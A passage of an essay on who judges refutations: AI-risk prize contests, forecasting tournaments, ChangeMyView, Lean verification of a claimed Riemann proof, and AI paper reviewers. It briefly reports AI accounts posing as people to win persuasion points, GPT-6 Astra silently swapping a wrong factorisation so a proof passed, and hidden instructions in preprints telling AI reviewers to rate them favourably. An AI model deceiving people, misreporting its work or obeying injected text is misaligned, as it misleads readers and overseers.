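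The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, out of a possible $50,000 each, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC had said from the start that it could break every method it had thought of, and none of the proposals solved the problem.

### A contest for critics of effective altruism

Later in 2022, the EA Forum's staff ran a contest for criticism of effective altruism, including work on AI risk. The judges, mostly from within the movement, read 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. At least two judges scored each entry. One of the three top awards, $20,000, went to Jennifer Lin's review of an influential report that forecasts AI by comparing the computing power needed to train it with estimates from biology. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of the time could reach human-level ability just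 by getting bigger. The judges thought this was a central objection but wished she had said more about what to believe instead.

The entry with the clearest effect won only $1,000. It argued that GiveWell, which recommends charities, had ignored the possibility that the benefits of deworming children might fade over time. GiveWell's response is better evidence of a changed mind than any of the judges' scores. GiveWell agreed that accounting for this possibility would lower its estimate, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected $2–8 million in grants.

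Another entry argued that the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, created conflicts of interest that the movement hadn't acknowledged. It won no prize, although one judge listed it among the entries worth reading. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after the results, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The essay had pointed to a serious weakness while there was still time to look into it, though it hadn't predicted the fraud.

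The organisers had also said in *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* that they might award $100,000 for work likely to cause a major change of course, but they didn't award it. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the prize money but objected to the contest's framing and listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists rarely questioned. The judges gave him $1,000, though many of them disagreed with his claims.

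### The AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, held a contest for essays that could change its views on when transformative AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. Open Philanthropy employees judged the entries.

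Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its makers' control. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won the other for an argument about interest rates. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

$$r=\rho+\gamma g,$$

where $\rho$ measures people's impatience, $g$ is the growth they expect in their spending, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If markets expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction, $r$ should therefore be high. It wasn't, so the essay concluded that markets didn't expect either.

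Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal, and he was confused that the essay had won. He thought the essay showed only that traders weren't taking AI into account. One reader considered it "all but entirely refuted" by this obvious reply. Another answered that traders lose money when they are wrong, so their opinion is at least some evidence.

Matthew Barnett objected that news of transformative AI might make people more eager to invest, which would increase the supply of savings and could push interest rates down. If he is right, we can't tell from low rates what traders believe about it.

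The contest didn't settle any of this. Schukraft said the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The judges didn't say which arguments had persuaded them, so readers couldn't tell which claims they thought were sound. Schukraft also said he wouldn't describe the essays as "collectively moving our views a ton". Mowshowitz hadn't thought to enter his rebuttal, and later regretted it.

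### Months of discussion, little movement

The funder gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. From June to October 2022, 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on various risks estimated the chances of several catastrophes. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, and the institute later mixed the two groups.

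Nobody can settle a question about the year 2100 in time to pay the winners, so the institute also paid people for persuading others and for predicting what other participants would say, much as peer prediction does.

The tournament changed few minds. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

In 2023 the institute tried a smaller format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

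The two sides also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Probability theory implies that, before they know the answer, people can't expect it to raise or lower their estimate on average. If someone's estimate is 20% and they think "yes" and "no" are equally likely, a "yes" that would raise the estimate to 25% has to be balanced by a "no" that would lower it to 15%.

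One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point on average.

The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such harm could come, which may explain why questions ending in 2030 did so little to settle it.

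Some of the first tournament's short-run questions have been resolved, and the institute checked them in 2025. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| AI result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
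| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who had trusted the groups equally should have come to favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1 on the Olympiad result alone. But across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who had forecast well also didn't systematically give higher or lower chances of extinction. The check therefore weakens the superforecasters' case on the speed of AI progress, but does little to resolve the argument about whether AI would kill everyone.

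### A point for changing someone's mind

ChangeMyView, a Reddit community, lets people who post an opinion judge other users' arguments against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even slightly, the poster awards its author a "delta" and explains what changed. Other readers can also award a delta if a reply changes their minds.

A delta carries more information than an upvote because it identifies a person, a claim and a reason. It also rewards disagreement, since the rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the view or ask for clarification.

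But that rule works the same way when the view is correct. If someone posts that Distler and Garibaldi refuted Lisi's theory, a user can earn a delta by adding a sensible qualification or by talking the poster out of a true belief. In the second case, a poster who could spot the mistake wouldn't give a delta, so the system is least reliable on subjects that posters don't understand.

On Reddit's ChangeMyView, users award a delta to replies that change their view. In 2016 Chenhao Tan and colleagues found that people who replied early won more deltas, as did replies whose wording differed more from the original post. The second finding may mean that new ideas persuade people, but neither timing nor wording has much to do with whether a reply is correct.

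In 2025 the community's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written replies. Some of the accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. An invented life story can change someone's mind as well as a real one, and together the accounts earned more than 100 deltas.

### Who decides that a refutation is correct

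The schemes differ most in who gives the verdict, and in whether that person has a stake in it.

| Scheme | Who decides | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refutations track (proposed) | Peer reviewers, after the authors reply | Usually none |
| ERROR | The project, then the journal | The journal published the paper |
| ELK prize | ARC, by describing a counterexample | ARC wanted a solution |
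| EA criticism contest | A panel mostly from the movement | Often part of what entrants criticised |
| AI Worldviews Contest | The funder's employees | Entrants were challenging their views |
| Persuasion tournament | Events, for short-run questions only | None |
| ChangeMyView | Whoever held the view | It was their own opinion |

Judges whose own views are under attack aren't always worse than neutral ones, because their acceptance of a refutation is stronger evidence that it is valid. The same is true of a supporter's upvote for an objection to *AI 2027*. Suppose a neutral judge accepts 80% of valid refutations and 20% of invalid ones, while a judge with a stake accepts 30% of valid ones and 2% of invalid ones. The neutral judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a refutation is valid by 4, and the other judge's multiplies them by 15.

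A judge with a stake in the outcome discourages people from writing refutations. If writing one takes $5,000 worth of someone's time, a critic who is right needs a prize of $6,250 to break even with a neutral judge and about $16,700 with a judge who has a stake. Rejection by the judge with a stake is also very weak evidence against a refutation, since it lowers the odds that the refutation is valid by less than a third. A neutral judge's rejection would cut those odds to a quarter of their previous value.

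Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, also offers a bounty on his own papers. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he promises to pay €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement, or else to explain why he thinks it isn't an error. He both judges the criticism and pays for it, as Lifland did when he gave titotal $500 for criticising his forecast. But Arslan also promises to post a note on the page in every case, so readers can see what he turned down and why.

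## Proof checkers and AI reviewers

Arslan decides for himself whether a reported error in his work is real. For a mathematical proof, a program called a proof assistant can settle the question by checking every step against fixed rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many readers like it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its users write definitions, a statement and a proof. Suppose the definition is that a whole number $n$ is even if $n=2k$ for some whole number $k$, and the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In the proof, the user starts with $a=2j$ and $b=2k$, gives $j+k$ as the whole number the definition requires, and uses the distributive law to show that $2j+2k=2(j+k)$. Lean rejects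 the proof without this last step, which most readers would skip.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes the final check. People and AI systems can find a proof any way they like, because it doesn't count until the kernel accepts it. They can also cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics.

Formalizing a proof used to be too slow for settling ordinary disputes. Hales notes that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians now use AI to check their own papers in Lean, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions for doing so.

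### Four checks on the Riemann proof

Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later called that figure a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

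A vote that day would have been nearly worthless. Alpöge had also posted a short note sketching the ideas. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Volunteers worked through all four, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

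The first question is whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq-2,-4,-6,\dots,\quad s\neq1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The zeta function $\zeta$ is also zero at the negative even numbers, which the hypothesis has always excluded. At $s=1$ it has no finite value, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so the definition excludes that point too.

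Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Compiling a large proof takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output file.

The third is whether the code proves that statement rather than one that only looks the same. Someone could redefine a term deep in the code so that the hypothesis became trivially true. Two separate programs compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with Mathlib's statement and found that the two matched. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, adds that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A search also found no "sorry", the word that tells Lean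 to accept a step without proof.

The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Lean's own checker accepted every part, and so did four other kernels. A few slower runs were still going on the morning of 22 November, after the certification, but no check had rejected the proof.

Dozens of successful compilations are useful mainly for making a faulty computer or a misreported result unlikely. One unexplained rejection by a sound checker would have outweighed them all, whereas one downvote among dozens of upvotes changes almost nothing.

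People still had to decide whether the formal statement was the right one, but they had to agree only on a short definition and the terms it used, which number theorists could read in full. The exact statement matters because Alpöge's code proves the generalised hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, while mathematicians often use the name for a much broader claim.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

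In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers posted a fix for Lean's bug one hour after receiving a report of it.

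In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. This is a fair challenge to the idea that more checkers mean more safety. However, the copy of nanoda was a week old, and its developers had already fixed the bug, so a current copy would apparently have rejected the proof.

Checkers can make correlated errors just as voters can. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design, so its agreement with the kernel would have added no evidence. Because AI had become good at finding such bugs, Lean's developers wanted a checker that was itself proved sound.

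de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the result, con-leche. Claude wrote it under close human supervision, along with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A translation into another language, con-ron, guards against bugs in the software that runs con-leche. Both accepted the Riemann proof.

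Breitner, who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to.

### A human draft and a popular refutation

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo meant to prove a broader version of the hypothesis. Vakil said in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Masullo had used no AI and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been checking the work for months. He said it was "so far looking good" and that they had planned to spend another year polishing it.

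About eight hours later, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found using different AI models. IANS (2026) reported that Masullo would have to resolve these problems before mathematicians could accept the proof. Experts took about a week to work out what was wrong with Deolalikar's much shorter paper.

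The reports show that the draft isn't yet a proof, but its approach may still work. According to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps, and it isn't clear how many of the AI-assisted reports described new ones. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready, which is better evidence of its state than the number of complaints.

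Errors are almost inevitable in a draft this long. Suppose each page has five steps that could go wrong and Masullo gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 4,700 are right is

$$0.999^{4700}\approx0.009,$$

or less than 1%. Most mistakes would be easy to repair, but a reader can't know that in advance.

Neither outcome depended on popularity. Mathematicians accepted a proof that none of them could explain from start to finish, and the reported problems kept them from accepting another that a respected expert had vouched for.

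Popular accounts did spread a false refutation, though. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a self-described physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in his proof, and she kept saying the proof was wrong after the certification. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that accounts with 170,000 to 264,000 followers shared one of her posts, and that Gary Marcus helped amplify her claims. A reader who saw only the shares could easily have believed her. But anyone refuting a Lean proof has to show which of the four checks went wrong, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat most of those checks.

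The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that passing these checks isn't enough, because a proof must also be intelligible to people and give them insight. That is a good reason to want a readable version, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the theorem is true.

### When the code and the paper differ

Most formal proofs accompany a written paper, and readers naturally assume that the code verifies the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it may not. Their simplest example is a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem says that $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The written proof relies on the factorisation

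$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2,$$

which is wrong, since at $x=0$ the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$.

When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

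This happens because the AI keeps revising its proof until Lean accepts it. Lean tests whether the final version proves the theorem, but nothing tests whether it follows the paper's argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the paper bounds a function and its first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs $m+5$. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem still stands. But Lean hasn't verified those steps as written, so a mathematician who wants to reuse one should check it separately.

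They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Their examples are more encouraging, since GPT-6 Astra described each Navier–Stokes mismatch in just over three minutes. However, they had told it which step worried them, and they give no error rate.

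Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who takes the presence of Lean code as a sign that a paper is correct would be misled.

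Even an expert can struggle to check a statement if it depends on many new definitions. Buzzard's easiest example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and every $n\ge3$. It looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so $0^3+0^3=0^3$ makes it false. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

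### How many errors AI reviewers find

Most papers contain claims that no proof assistant can check, such as experimental results. AI reviewers read these papers as a human referee would and list possible mistakes. They can miss real errors, which wastes readers' time, or report errors that aren't there, which wastes authors' time.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on papers already published at leading AI conferences and in a journal. It looked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. The average number of reported mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most of the mistakes were minor, and longer papers could explain part of the rise.

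Reports with a false-alarm rate of one in six are useful to an author checking a single draft, but the rate is more of a problem for a conference. If 5,000 papers each received six reports, about 5,000 of the 30,000 reports would be wrong, and someone would have to identify them.

A harder test gave much worse results. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues collected 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tried found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were among the 91.

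The two precision figures, 83% and 6%, measure different things. Bianchi and colleagues counted any genuine mistake as a success, while Son and colleagues counted only the known errors, so a model got no credit for finding a real but unlisted mistake. The 21% is more troubling because the model missed most of the errors that had mattered. If a reviewer finds only a fifth of serious errors, a clean report lowers the odds that a paper has one by at most about a fifth.

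Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, and the reports on Masullo's draft suggest that newer models are better at finding errors. But that case doesn't give an error rate, because Vakil didn't say how many false alarms people received from their models before they wrote to him.

Conferences have tried AI in peer review on a large scale, but have mostly measured whether people found it helpful. At ICLR 2025, an AI system sent suggestions to the writers of thousands of randomly chosen reviews, for example asking them to make a vague criticism more specific. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another large AI conference, gave each of the roughly 23,000 papers under full review an AI-written review as well as human ones. In a survey, authors and committee members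 rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy. These ratings are encouraging, but they are opinions, and an author may not notice an error that the AI also missed.

### Fluent and familiar arguments

Presentation can sway an AI judge, much as it can sway a forum voter. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). They took answers containing a list, made the list longer by rewording its items without adding information, and asked AI judges to compare the two versions. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, so this weakness shrank quickly as models improved. The judges also sometimes changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, which is another example of position bias.

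Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models, compared with human judges, gave higher ratings to answers to which they assigned higher probabilities, whether or not they had written them. Models assign higher probabilities to text that resembles their training data. This would be a serious problem for a new refutation, which may use unusual concepts to attack a claim that appears many times in the training data.

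Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Authors can also try to influence AI reviewers directly. In July 2025, Nikkei reported that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI systems to review them favourably. Such instructions would not affect Lean's kernel, because it doesn't process prose.

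It is safer to ask an AI reviewer for claims that others can check. A reader can check "Equation 4 fails at $x=0$" in ten seconds, however biased the model is, while "This argument is weak" is an opinion that may reflect the model's bias. ARC used a similar rule when it rejected ELK proposals by describing a specific counterexample.

### What this can check in an argument about AI risk

A machine can usually check some parts of an argument about AI risk but not others. The table separates these parts for some arguments from the disputes over *AI 2027* and "AGI Ruin".

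| Part | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The speed-up formula in the *AI 2027* model | Run it and compare it with the write-up |
| Calculation | Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months | Prove it in Lean |
| Citation | A source supports the claim attributed to it | Read the source, with or without AI |
| Inference | From "one critical try" to "no learning beforehand" | Lean, once someone has stated the premises formally |
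| Premise | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Evidence, where there is any |
| Definition | What counts as "seeking power" | People have to agree on it |

The first three rows cover more than they seem to. An AI reviewer that compared the *AI 2027* code with the team's description of it might have found the speed-up bug before publication. Checking whether a cited paper exists is even easier. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported finding more than 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted.

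Formalising an inference can also help when people disagree about its conclusion. For Lean to accept the step from "one critical try" to "no learning beforehand", Yudkowsky would have to state his premise about weak and strong systems, which Christiano could then reject. The check would show exactly where they disagree, but not who is right.

A theorem about power-seeking has the same limitation. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied simplified environments in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They defined power roughly as the ability to achieve many goals, and proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. A proof assistant could check every step of the proof.

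A proof checker couldn't check whether a trained AI behaves like the optimal agent in the theorem, or whether the theorem's definition of power captures what worries people about a takeover. Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, is easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agreed long ago on what it means. But most of the dispute over the claim that a capable AI would seek power is about that question.
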